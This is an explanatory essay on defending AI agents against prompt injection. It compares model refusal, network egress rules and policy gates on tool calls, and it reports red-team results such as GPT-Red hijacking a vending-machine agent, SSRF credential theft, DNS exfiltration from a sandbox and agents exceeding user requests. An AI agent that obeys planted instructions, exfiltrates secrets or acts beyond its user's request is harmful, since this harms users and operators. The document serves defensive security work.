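A failure rate measured on a fixed set of attacks doesn't account for attackers who learn from refusals. An *adaptive* attacker, such as GPT-Red, rewords its attack after each failure and tries again. In scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, OpenAI found that it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, whereas human testers managed 13%. GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it against, up to and including GPT-5.5. A company that had relied on the human result would have greatly overestimated its model's resistance to attack.

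GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave it a description of the system and a simulated copy, which it used to develop attacks before trying them on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The cancellation was a confused-deputy attack on another user's records. The stakes were low, but criminals could also practise on a copy, since anyone can pay for access to the model behind a typical support agent and build a similar system around it.

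Persistence helps even a less elaborate attacker. Opus 4.6's failure rate on the graphical interface rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, and still reached 57.1% with additional safeguards. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. It was still below 80% after 200, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently.

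In the study of small models that Zorz describes, off-the-shelf attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded against up to 10% of 40 weak spots, but the researchers had picked those 40 because they looked vulnerable, so 10% is not an average rate. Retraining on a larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defence in three of four tests, which is more troubling for the case for relying on refusal. The larger collection may have repeated the same attack many times and so taught the models little about new ones.

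OpenAI would reply that GPT-Red avoids this problem because it stops earning rewards for an attack once the defenders have learned to resist it, so it has to find another. The fall in successful attacks from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 supports that. The difficulty of copying the method also supports it, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself and trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind, which few criminals could match.

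But Sol's 0.05% failure rate measures its resistance to an attacker that had helped to train it. Attacks from Gray Swan's contests, with 15 attempts per scenario, still broke the same model 27.0% of the time. Those attacks were indirect, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the outside test is the better guide to what an unfamiliar attacker could do. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Training has made attacks much harder, but none of the evidence suggests that it has made them impossible.

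### Refusal as one layer among several

Defenders of this view can argue that each refusal leaves less for the other defences to do, and few of them need the model to stop every attack. In the example of 1,000 attacks a day, suppose a second defence misses one bad call in a hundred. On its own, it would let through ten attacks a day. Behind Astra, it would face only about two bad calls a day and let one through roughly every seven weeks.

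The calculation assumes that the two defences fail independently. That is reasonable for a firewall, which doesn't read the planted text and so can't be fooled by it, but less so for an input classifier built on a similar language model, since wording that gets past one may well get past the other. The TicketOracle researchers reach a compatible conclusion, that a rule in the prompt is a useful guardrail but should not be the final security boundary.

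A model can't reliably refuse some attacks because it isn't consulted or lacks the information it needs. Pydantic AI downloaded attachments without consulting the model. Even a very cautious model in the shop's chatbot would have had to refuse everyone or guess whom to refuse. A redirect like the one Tenable used could also get past a careful model, which sees only the first address.

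## The case for closing the network path

A blocked request does no harm, whatever the model has read or decided to do, so this defence doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Engineers can set up the network so that the agent's machine can't connect to an admin panel, or configure the metadata service to reject the kind of request an agent's tool can send. Checking the final connection also catches requests that are redirected to a blocked address.

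A network rule that blocks an address also blocks it every time, whereas Claude Opus 4.6's ten refusals are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Better wording doesn't improve an attacker's odds, because the firewall doesn't process the prompt. The rule covers requests that no model composed, such as Pydantic AI's attachment downloads, and tools whose developers forgot to check addresses.

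### Capital One

The best-known theft of this kind happened in 2019 and did not involve an LLM. An intruder copied the personal details of about 100 million people from Capital One, a US bank that kept its data on servers rented from Amazon.

*Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), an FBI agent's sworn account, describes three commands. The bank had misconfigured a firewall, so commands from outside could reach one of its servers and run there. The first command obtained the credentials of a role with "WAF" in its name, short for web application firewall, software that screens requests to a website. The second used the role to list the bank's more than 700 storage folders. The third copied files from the folders that the role could read. The files held mostly credit card applications, with about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers.

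Capital One said the role did not normally list folders, so the second command was a warning sign. The copying took place on 22 March, but the bank learned of it only on 17 July, when a stranger emailed to say that some of its data seemed to be online.

The intruder was Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) says Thompson built scanners to find other Amazon customers with the same misconfiguration. According to a federal appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest, 2025), Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30. Thompson could copy data only where the credentials permitted it.

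These court documents don't specify where on the server the credentials came from. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, reported that the intruder had tricked the firewall into relaying requests to the metadata service. According to O'Gara (2019), Amazon told Senator Ron Wyden that it believed the intruder had used SSRF. On that account, the firewall was a confused deputy. It had a place on the bank's network and a role with access to the bank's files, and the intruder supplied the address for its requests.

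Amazon and its critics disagreed about how much the network path mattered. Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that "SSRF was not the primary factor". He blamed the misconfigured firewall and permissions that were probably broader than the bank had intended, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers* reported that an Amazon spokesperson said the intruder could have used other methods. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its competitors had dealt with SSRF years earlier (*Wyden and Warren to FTC*, Wyden's office).

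Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and for being slow to correct the deficiencies. Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined 80m for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020) lists the design of certain network security controls among the failings.

Amazon had a point about permissions, since the stolen credentials would have been far less valuable if their role had no access to the credit card applications. But only Amazon could change how the metadata service answered requests, and it did so three months after Schmidt's letter.

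### Version 2 of the metadata service

Version 2, which Amazon released in November 2019, requires an exchange before it issues any credentials. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes it:

1. A program on the machine asks the service for a session token. It has to use a PUT request, a type that web software normally uses for storing something, and include a header that says how long the token should last. The longest lifetime is six hours.
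2. The service returns a secret token. It refuses if the request carries the header that proxies usually add when they forward a request for somebody else.
3. The program sends a GET request for the role's credentials, with the token in another header.
4. The service checks the token and returns the credentials. The token works only from the machine that requested it, and when it expires the program has to return to step 1.

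A fetch tool like the one in TicketOracle takes a web address and sends a GET request to it. An injected model can give the tool the correct address for the credentials, but the service rejects the request because it has no token. The tool can't send the PUT request needed to get a token, and it couldn't put a token in a header anyway. A redirect changes the request's destination but doesn't turn a GET into a PUT. Llama 3.3, which obeyed every direct attack in the TicketOracle experiment, would have obtained nothing from this service.

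Amazon chose PUT after examining misconfigured firewalls like Capital One's and finding that the vast majority don't forward PUT requests. The analysis is Amazon's own and predates the common use of agents with general-purpose web tools. A tool that lets the model choose the request type and headers can complete all four steps, so a developer who adds those options for convenience removes the protection.

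#### The hop limit

Version 2 also protects machines that forward network traffic. Every packet carries a counter, and each device that forwards the packet subtracts one. The device that brings the counter to zero discards the packet. Amazon originally set the counter to 1 on the reply that contains the token. A program on the machine still receives the reply, because no device has forwarded it yet. If the owner has accidentally set up the machine to forward traffic for outsiders, the machine brings the counter to zero and discards the reply, so the token doesn't reach them.

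This causes trouble for *containers*, which are packaged programs that often have their own network connection inside the machine. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* explains that going to a container counts as an extra hop, so with a limit of 1 the program inside may never receive its token, and suggests raising the limit to 2. Machines running Amazon Linux 2023 start with a limit of 2 for this reason, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*. With a limit of 2, an agent in a container can obtain the machine's credentials. An operator whose agent doesn't need those credentials could set the limit to 1 to help prevent the agent from obtaining them.

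#### Machines that still answer version 1

Version 2 protects a machine only if version 1 is off. At launch, Amazon described version 1 as "fully secure" and left both versions on by default, so an attacker could still use version 1. InfoQ (2023) reported that new types of Amazon server would support only version 2 unless the customer turned version 1 back on. But AgentCore, a newer product, launched with version 1 available.

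Customers may have old software that works only with version 1. Amazon counts the version 1 requests on each machine, so an owner can see when it is safe to turn version 1 off. It also marks each set of credentials with the version that issued it, so a company can set a storage folder to reject credentials obtained through version 1, even while some of its machines still use that version.

### Google, Microsoft and containers

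Google and Microsoft protect their metadata services by requiring a fixed header in each request. Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata* says that the service denies any request without the header "Metadata-Flavor: Google", which indicates that the sender meant to request metadata. Microsoft's equivalent is "Metadata: true". Either requirement stops a tool that accepts only an address from reading the metadata.

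The value of the header is public, however, so anyone who can set headers can supply it. Tenable's researchers did so through Copilot Studio, and Krut through ChatGPT's Actions. Amazon says it found many SSRF flaws that let attackers set arbitrary headers, and argues that its own token exchange is always more effective than a fixed header. The argument is sound, because an attacker who can present Amazon's token in a header could also have presented a fixed one, but to get the token the attacker must first send a PUT request and read the reply. A blind attacker, who never sees replies, can't get the token.

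Containers on Amazon's Elastic Container Service usually get credentials for their own role from a separate address, 169.254.170.2, where version 2's exchange doesn't apply. A plain GET request to the full path returns the credentials. The path includes a long random identifier that the service places in the container's settings, so an attacker first needs a way to read those settings. A firewall rule that names only 169.254.169.254 doesn't cover this address.

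### Checking the destination

None of these protocols protects an admin panel. For that, the fetch tool has to check where each request is going, and the order of the steps matters:

1. Parse the address to find the host it names, and reject anything that isn't an ordinary web address. The code that later makes the connection should use the same parser, because two parsers can interpret an oddly written address differently.
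2. Resolve the host's name, which means asking the domain name system (DNS) for the numerical IP addresses behind it. People who own a domain can point it at any IP address, including an internal one, so an innocent-looking name proves nothing.
3. Reject the request if any of those IP addresses falls in an internal range. These ranges cover private networks, the machine itself, and the "link-local" block that contains both of Amazon's credential addresses. The check needs to include the newer IPv6 format, since Amazon's metadata service has an IPv6 address too.
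4. Connect to the IP address that passed the check, without looking up the name again. Otherwise an attacker's DNS server could return a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection.
5. If the reply is a redirect, treat the new address as a new request and return to step 1.

The checks in MLflow and Copilot Studio left out step 5, and those in Google's database toolbox left out steps 3 and 5. The steps are simple, but the record suggests that developers who write their own checks often leave one out, which is a reason to use a well-tested library.

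Even a complete check can miss an internal service. Some companies give a service a public IP address and rely on a firewall that admits only their own machines. The address passes step 3, and the firewall accepts the connection because it comes from the agent's server. An allow-list is stricter because it permits only listed sites. Microsoft's documentation server could have used one, since its tool needed only Microsoft's own pages.

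### Sending all traffic through a proxy

A destination check protects only the tool that contains it. A browser tool makes many connections of its own, and a developer may later add a tool without a check. *Default-deny egress* blocks every outbound connection from the agent's machine except those to a *proxy*, a separate server that makes approved connections on the machine's behalf. The proxy holds the allow-list and runs the destination check for every tool. If the firewall that blocks the other connections runs outside the agent's machine, it still restricts an attacker who manages to run code on that machine and bypass the fetch tool's check.

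The proxy handles only traffic that leaves the machine. Requests to the metadata service don't pass through it, and neither do requests between programs on the same machine. TicketOracle's administration interface shared a machine with the assistant, so the attack would not have passed through a proxy elsewhere on the network. The operator would have to move the interface to another machine or block the connection locally. Amazon lets customers restrict the metadata service with local firewall rules or turn it off.

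The allow-list can be stricter for some agents than others, depending on their job. A support assistant that reads its own company's help pages may need only two or three destinations. The travel assistant with the planted hotel review has to open sites that nobody listed in advance. Its proxy can still reject internal addresses, which would stop the theft at step 5, but it can't reliably tell the attacker's website from a small hotel's.

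### Running the agent's code without a role

An operator can also leave the machine without an execution role, so it has no cloud credentials to steal. Infosecurity Magazine reports that BeyondTrust recommends this for any Code Interpreter whose code doesn't need to use AWS.

An agent often needs AWS for part of its work, but the operator can split that work between two components. The component that runs untrusted code or opens strangers' web pages can have no AWS role, while the other holds the credentials and offers only a few fixed operations. Those operations still need their own checks, because an agent hijacked by prompt injection can call them. Removing the role also does not protect an admin panel that trusts the machine's network address.

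### What Silent Egress tested

In an experiment published in February 2026, Lan and colleagues compared instructions to the model with rules on the network. They measured whether secrets left the machine, the last stage of the hotel-review attack. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page, and the researchers hid instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instructions told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

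The agent contacted the attacker's server in 238 of 240 runs when the instructions asked for the whole secret, and in 185 of 240 when they asked for it in pieces, because the longer instructions gave the small model more chances to go wrong. Splitting still helps an attacker because a filter that looks for a complete key won't recognise four characters of one. The paper's figures on how much splitting hides need caution because they show less leakage in the first three requests than in the first alone, which is impossible under the paper's own definition.

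The researchers then tested defences on one combination, a whole secret requested in the body of a page that the agent opened directly. Each defence had 30 runs:

| Defence | Model attempted the request | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Written rule to ignore instructions in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Rule and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
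| Allow-list of domains | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The allow-list result is the most convincing. The model followed the attacker's instructions in all 30 runs, but no data got out. Thirty runs would be a small sample for measuring how often a model refuses, but here ordinary code did the blocking by checking each domain against a list, so 3,000 runs would have given the same result.

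The other network results are weaker than they look. The "redirect detection" test involved no redirects. The filter blocked bare IP addresses, certain domain endings, and paths containing words such as "collect". The paper's sample attack uses an address with "collect" in it, but a real attacker would pick a different word. The last two filters act on a request after the model has composed it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries, yet attempts fell to 23.3% and to zero. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how it could detect the monitoring. Without an explanation, the zeros can't count as evidence that the filters work.

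The written rule would probably do better with a stronger model. In the TicketOracle experiment, a written rule stopped every direct attack on all seven models. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much worse prompt rules would perform than the allow-list in a leading product. The allow-list's result still holds because it didn't depend on the model.

The experiment was also an easy test of the allow-list, because the attacker's domain was plainly not on it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could send data through a legitimate site they have broken into, or through a trusted site that redirects visitors elsewhere. An attacker could also use an approved site where anyone can open an account, such as a file-sharing service. One of the four approved domains in the experiment had a name suggesting the company's internal services. The list kept secrets from leaving, but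 it would have let an injected agent call that internal host.

### Code that can follow the steps

Code running on the machine can complete version 2's exchange, and Amazon's announcement shows how to do it in two commands. Many agents write and run code, so an attacker who can influence that code doesn't need a fetch tool.

The flaws that BeyondTrust found in AgentCore's Code Interpreter show that an attacker may need to control only a package's name. Amazon's helper for installing Python packages inserted that name into a command, so a crafted name could add another command, such as one that read the role's credentials.

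*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes the repairs. The first version of the helper blocked an incomplete list of characters (CVE-2026-12530). In April 2026 Amazon replaced the list with a pattern that names had to match, but the pattern was too loose in one place, and researcher Sergio Garcia got past it (CVE-2026-16796). The July version makes the system treat the whole name as text, so no part of it can run as a command. Parameterised queries protect databases on the same principle. For customers who can't upgrade, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises against passing untrusted or model-generated names to the helper.

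To obtain the credentials, an attacker needed a way to influence the package name, a vulnerable version of the helper, and an interpreter with a role attached. The attack did not break the microVM's isolation. Removing the role would have prevented the theft even though requiring version 2 would not, so removing the role is the more dependable measure wherever an agent runs code.

### Name lookups as a way out

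An attacker who can run code on a machine with no internet connection may still be able to get data out through DNS lookups. Amazon originally advertised the Sandbox mode of AgentCore's Code Interpreter as providing "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that lookups could leave the sandbox. When the researchers told a sandboxed interpreter to contact a server they controlled, the connection failed, but the lookup of the server's name reached them.

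To look up a name, a machine sends a query to a nearby DNS server, which returns the matching IP address. If that server doesn't have the answer, the query is forwarded until it reaches the server responsible for the domain. Anyone who registers a domain can run that server. The query contains the name, so code in the sandbox can send out stolen data by writing it into the name. The numbers in the returned IP address can carry instructions back. Each exchange holds only a few characters, but a program can make thousands of them.

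BeyondTrust built a complete attack on this. It planted instructions in a spreadsheet, which a user might give a chatbot to analyse. If the model follows the instructions when it writes its analysis code, the code sends lookups and carries out the commands that come back. In the demonstration, the researchers used the interpreter's role to list storage folders and copy out mock customer records and API keys.

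The possible damage again depended on the interpreter's role. BeyondTrust says the starter toolkit's default role could read every storage folder, database table and stored secret in the account, which is broader than the wildcards Unit 42 documented. It also says customers could easily give an interpreter a role meant for another AgentCore component. An interpreter with no role would have exposed much less, though an attacker could still have used the lookups to extract any file a user had uploaded to the session.

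Amazon's response changed several times. BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and Amazon deployed a fix on 1 November but then withdrew it. In December it decided to change the documentation instead of fixing the problem. When BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, Amazon said that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that sandbox mode allowed lookups because the interpreter needed them to reach S3, Amazon's storage service, and said that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode, in which they control the network themselves. Amazon closed the channel on 15 April, and BeyondTrust confirms that the method no longer works.

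The explanation made technical sense, since software normally finds S3 by name. But customers had chosen the mode because of a promise, and allowing the lookups broke it. The April fix also suggests that Amazon could keep storage working without letting lookups reach third parties' servers.

Customers who move to VPC mode still have to restrict DNS lookups themselves. BeyondTrust's advice includes a DNS firewall, which refuses to look up names outside an approved list. Gebala, a cloud engineer, argues in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that VPC mode still leaks lookups. He also wrote a tool for auditing such settings, but his point agrees with BeyondTrust's advice. An egress proxy can also help, because if it does all the lookups, the agent's machine doesn't need DNS access to the outside.

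### Traffic that the network has to allow

The rules so far only block destinations an agent doesn't need, so they can't protect the ones it does. A support agent that issues refunds must be able to reach the refund service, so the firewall must allow its requests. If planted text leads the model to refund the wrong customer, the request still goes from the approved machine to the approved address, so the firewall allows it.

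A proxy can narrow this a little by examining more than the address. It might let the agent read from an internal service but block requests that change anything, or allow the order pages on a host but block the administration pages. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, because encryption normally hides everything in a web request except the host. That makes the proxy a valuable target, and someone has to update its rules whenever the service changes.

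Even a decrypting proxy has trouble protecting other people's records, because the hotel manager's agent sends its requests for hotel 7 and hotel 12 to the same service with the same credential. To catch a wrong hotel number, the proxy would need to identify the user behind each request, look up which hotels that user may see and check the number in the request against them. For the regional manager, who may see both hotels, it would also need a record of the current task. A firewall has none of this information, but the runtime has much of it when it executes a tool call.

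## The case for checking every tool call outside the model

When the runtime receives a tool call, it can identify the logged-in user, the tool the model chose and the values the model supplied. Engineers who favour this defence have ordinary code decide at that point whether the call may run, by comparing it with rules the company wrote beforehand and without involving the model.

A model can act only through other software. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore concludes that companies should treat the model as an untrusted actor and put their controls where its output becomes an action. Mellafe Zuvic describes the model as an untrusted parser that turns messy text into a well-formed request. The company should trust that request no more than text a stranger types into a web form.

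A correct rule blocks a bad tool call regardless of its cause. The same code denies a payment to an unknown account whether the model read a planted email, misread a legitimate one or has a backdoor trained into it. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute call denying tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents, in guidance described in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

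### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers already restrict agents by choosing which tools the model can use. A support agent might have a tool for refunds but none for deleting accounts. Mellafe Zuvic calls this *capability gating*, where a "capability" is a tool available to the agent, not one of Hardy's unforgeable references. *Per-call authorization* checks whether this user may make this call with these values. Capability gating alone allows every call the support agent makes to its refund tool, even when the model has filled in an attacker's account number.

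Frameworks often check the format of the arguments too, but an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's.

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three popular software packages for building agents. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, finds the tool by name, usually checks the format of the input and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but by default these can't block it. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments, limits the agent to a list of actions and to what its Stripe key permits. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and other values as the model wrote them.

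Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal code ran it against a mock payment system. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit doesn't show that applications built with these frameworks are insecure, because a developer can put the check inside the tool, as Quarkslab did in its medical assistant. A framework's makers also can't know which accounts a particular shop pays. The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's remote MCP server may do more. But a developer who adds nothing gets no check on the values, and the leak of strangers' addresses by one shop's chatbot suggests that some developers add nothing.

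### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It compares each proposed call with a policy that the operator wrote, in five stages:

1. Scope: the gate looks up the tool in the policy and denies the call if the tool isn't listed.
2. Allowed values: for each argument that the policy restricts, the model's value has to be on the operator's list.
3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, the amount has to be a finite number between zero and the tool's limit.
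4. Protection against repeats: some tools need an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a request it has already processed. The gate denies the call if the trusted session data contains no key.
5. Default deny: the gate allows only calls that have passed every stage, and it treats any error in its own code as a denial.

An early version of the third stage denied amounts above the limit. It let through NaN, the special value computers use for "not a number", because every greater-than comparison with NaN is false. The current rule requires the amount to be within the range, and NaN fails that test.

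Suppose a shop's agent has two tools. One makes payouts, and the policy allows only the shop's own verified account, up to $500, with a key. The other reads web pages, and the policy allows only two help pages. Three calls would go as follows:

| Stage | Pay $200 to the shop's account | Pay $200 to an attacker's account | Open the metadata service's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Passes | Passes | Passes |
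| Allowed values | Passes | Denied | Denied |
| Money ceiling | Passes | Not reached | Not reached |
| Repeats | Passes | Not reached | Not reached |
| Result | Runs | Does not run | Does not run |

Limiting which tools the agent can call would not, by itself, have blocked any of the three calls. The third is easy to block because this agent needs only two pages, so its list of allowed pages can be short. A browsing agent such as the travel assistant couldn't work with such a short list. Any fetch tool also still needs the destination check described earlier to catch redirects.

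In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 fixed attempts to bypass it, which included altered spellings, values of the wrong type and strange amounts of money. A model then played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the gate's reason after each denial. The gate denied all 29 unauthorized attempts, and the other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. The gate also allowed all ten legitimate calls. In a payment scenario, two cheaper models of the kind that did badly in the 27-model comparison tried to pay the attacker in all ten trials, and the gate stopped every payment.

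Because the gate is ordinary code, the variety of the attempts matters more than their number. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the gate and the 48 attempts, then fixed the flaw they exposed. The zeros show that the gate handles the problems Mellafe Zuvic thought of, plus those that one attacking model found in 40 rounds. The ten legitimate calls are weaker evidence, because false denials depend mostly on whether the operator keeps its lists up to date. If the shop changes its bank, payouts will fail until somebody adds the new account.

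The published procedure also applies the same list to every user. That suits a shop with one payout account, but the hotels a manager may look up depend on the manager.

### Policy engines and Amazon's gateway

A *policy engine*, software that makes authorization decisions using rules stored apart from the application's code, can handle rules that depend on the user. *OPA / Rego (Open Policy Agent)* describes one of the most widely used engines, which checks a request, such as an agent's call to a tool, against rules and data and returns a decision. Its rules can use outside data, such as a table of the hotels each manager runs. tianpan.co (2026) puts the engine's response time at well under a millisecond but warns that rules that look simple in English can be hard to write in its language, Rego.

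Cedar, a language from Amazon, is deliberately more limited. A rule specifies a user, an action, a resource and some conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a user named "refund-agent" may issue refunds below $500. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it.

Because Cedar has no loops or stored state, other software can analyse its rules mathematically. AWS gives the example of a bulk-discount rule that excludes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but it allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked. The analysis shows that the new rule is more permissive.

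Amazon made the Cedar-based policy layer of its agent platform generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The layer works at the AgentCore Gateway, which sits between an agent and its remote tools. Once an operator attaches a policy, the gateway denies every call that no rule permits. It also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny.

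The gateway takes facts about the user from a login token, which the model can't alter, and the tool's arguments from the model's call. Operators have to distinguish between these sources when they write rules. One of AWS's sample rules forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, but it reads the order date from the arguments. A prompt-injected model could get around the rule by supplying a recent date, unless the refund tool checks that date against the order record. A limit on the refund amount doesn't have this weakness, because the tool pays the amount the gateway checked.

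Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before it runs, and offers its own toolkit to add one. The OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ* presents a draft standard that would turn an MCP call into a request any policy engine could evaluate, for example to decide whether Alice may look up customer 12345.

### Who may write the policy

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output. If planted text changes the account number in a proposed payment, the gate can still check that number against the operator's list of verified accounts, which the text can't change. If the model could add to that list, the same text could change the list too, and the gate would approve the payment. The TicketOracle researchers exploited this weakness when they told Llama in a review that its allow-list had been expanded. Mellafe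 Zuvic extends the ban to models that help write the policy in advance.

Amazon doesn't go that far. In its system, an administrator describes the rules in English and a model drafts them in Cedar. Software then confirms that the draft refers to real tools and looks for rules that allow everything or can never apply. The drafting model doesn't read customers' messages, so the risk is much smaller than if the agent wrote its own rules. But the mathematical checks can't catch a draft that allows $500 when the administrator meant $50. The software also uses the tools' descriptions, which may come from an outside MCP server. An administrator can catch both kinds of problem by reading the finished rules, and Cedar's readability makes this easier.

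*Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) would let AI agents propose the rules that will constrain their own behaviour under OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. This could be useful if a proposal can only narrow what the agent may already do. Otherwise, an agent that has read planted text could ask for the access the attacker wants.

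### Calls that the rules allow

Even a correct policy can't distinguish a wanted call from an unwanted one when it permits both. The regional manager is allowed to look up hotel 12, so the gate approves the call whether the manager or a supplier's email prompted it.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measured this in a sandbox. The sandbox results come from the October version, which corrected several claims in the August original. The agent read stored records and could delete files. One component checked each record's cryptographic signature before the model saw the record. Another required a token, valid for one folder, before carrying out a deletion. The runtime held the tokens and never showed them to the model.

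The signature check rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. In other trials, models tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder the token permitted, and none of the deletions ran. In 34 of those attempts, the model used a link inside that folder that led out of it. A check that read only the text of the path would have allowed all 34.

Leong then tested what happens when a trusted component signs an attacker's text, as a program that imports emails into an agent's memory might do if it signs everything it imports. The signature is genuine, so the record reaches the model. When the runtime held no token, the software denied all 123 deletion attempts. When it held a token for the folder the attacker had chosen, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials (74%). Deletions the owner wanted went ahead in 120 of 150 trials (80%), and most failures came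 from a limit on the model's output length.

The gate treated the two kinds of deletion alike because its rules did not distinguish between them. A valid signature proves which program passed the text on, but not that anyone with authority over the files wanted them deleted. The importing program had itself become a confused deputy by signing the attacker's text. Leong presents the experiment as a test that the code works correctly, not as an estimate of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

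#### Rules about several calls

A series of permitted calls can also produce a result the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the call passes because the tool and the recipient are both approved.

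Amazon has extended Cedar with a language called Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier calls in the same session. An operator can require approval before a transfer or limit a running total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats AWS's warning that it is easy to write a rule that adds up completed transfers when it should add up requests. If the limit is $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, such a rule allows all three because none has completed yet. Adding up requests would lead the rule to deny the third.

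These rules have drawbacks. Cedar's mathematical analysis doesn't work on them, and they need a trustworthy record of past calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's ID, so the caller can reset any count to zero by starting a new session.

A rule based on earlier calls, such as one that forbids sending anything outside the company once the agent has read confidential data, would block the correct auditor's report too, because the agent has to read the invoices to calculate the totals. To tell the two reports apart, the software would need a record of what went into each.

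### Asking a person

Many agents pause for a person's approval before they act, because the person may know whether a call is wanted. This also checks each call outside the model, with a person in place of the policy engine, but people have turned out to be unreliable reviewers.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

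| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% |

More information helped, but reviewers with the best display still approved about one forbidden request in four. Linking the steps worked better than a plain log, but the difference may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

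These volunteers knew that judging requests was their task. People who are busy with something else do worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone proves little. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did programming tasks, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

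An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with that check. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, so the gap may be smaller in real work. The automated check is also a model, so it shares some weaknesses of relying on refusal. Still, the decline over a session fits other research. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched to approving everything automatically.

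Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Some were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% of participants also let the agent read private messages. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

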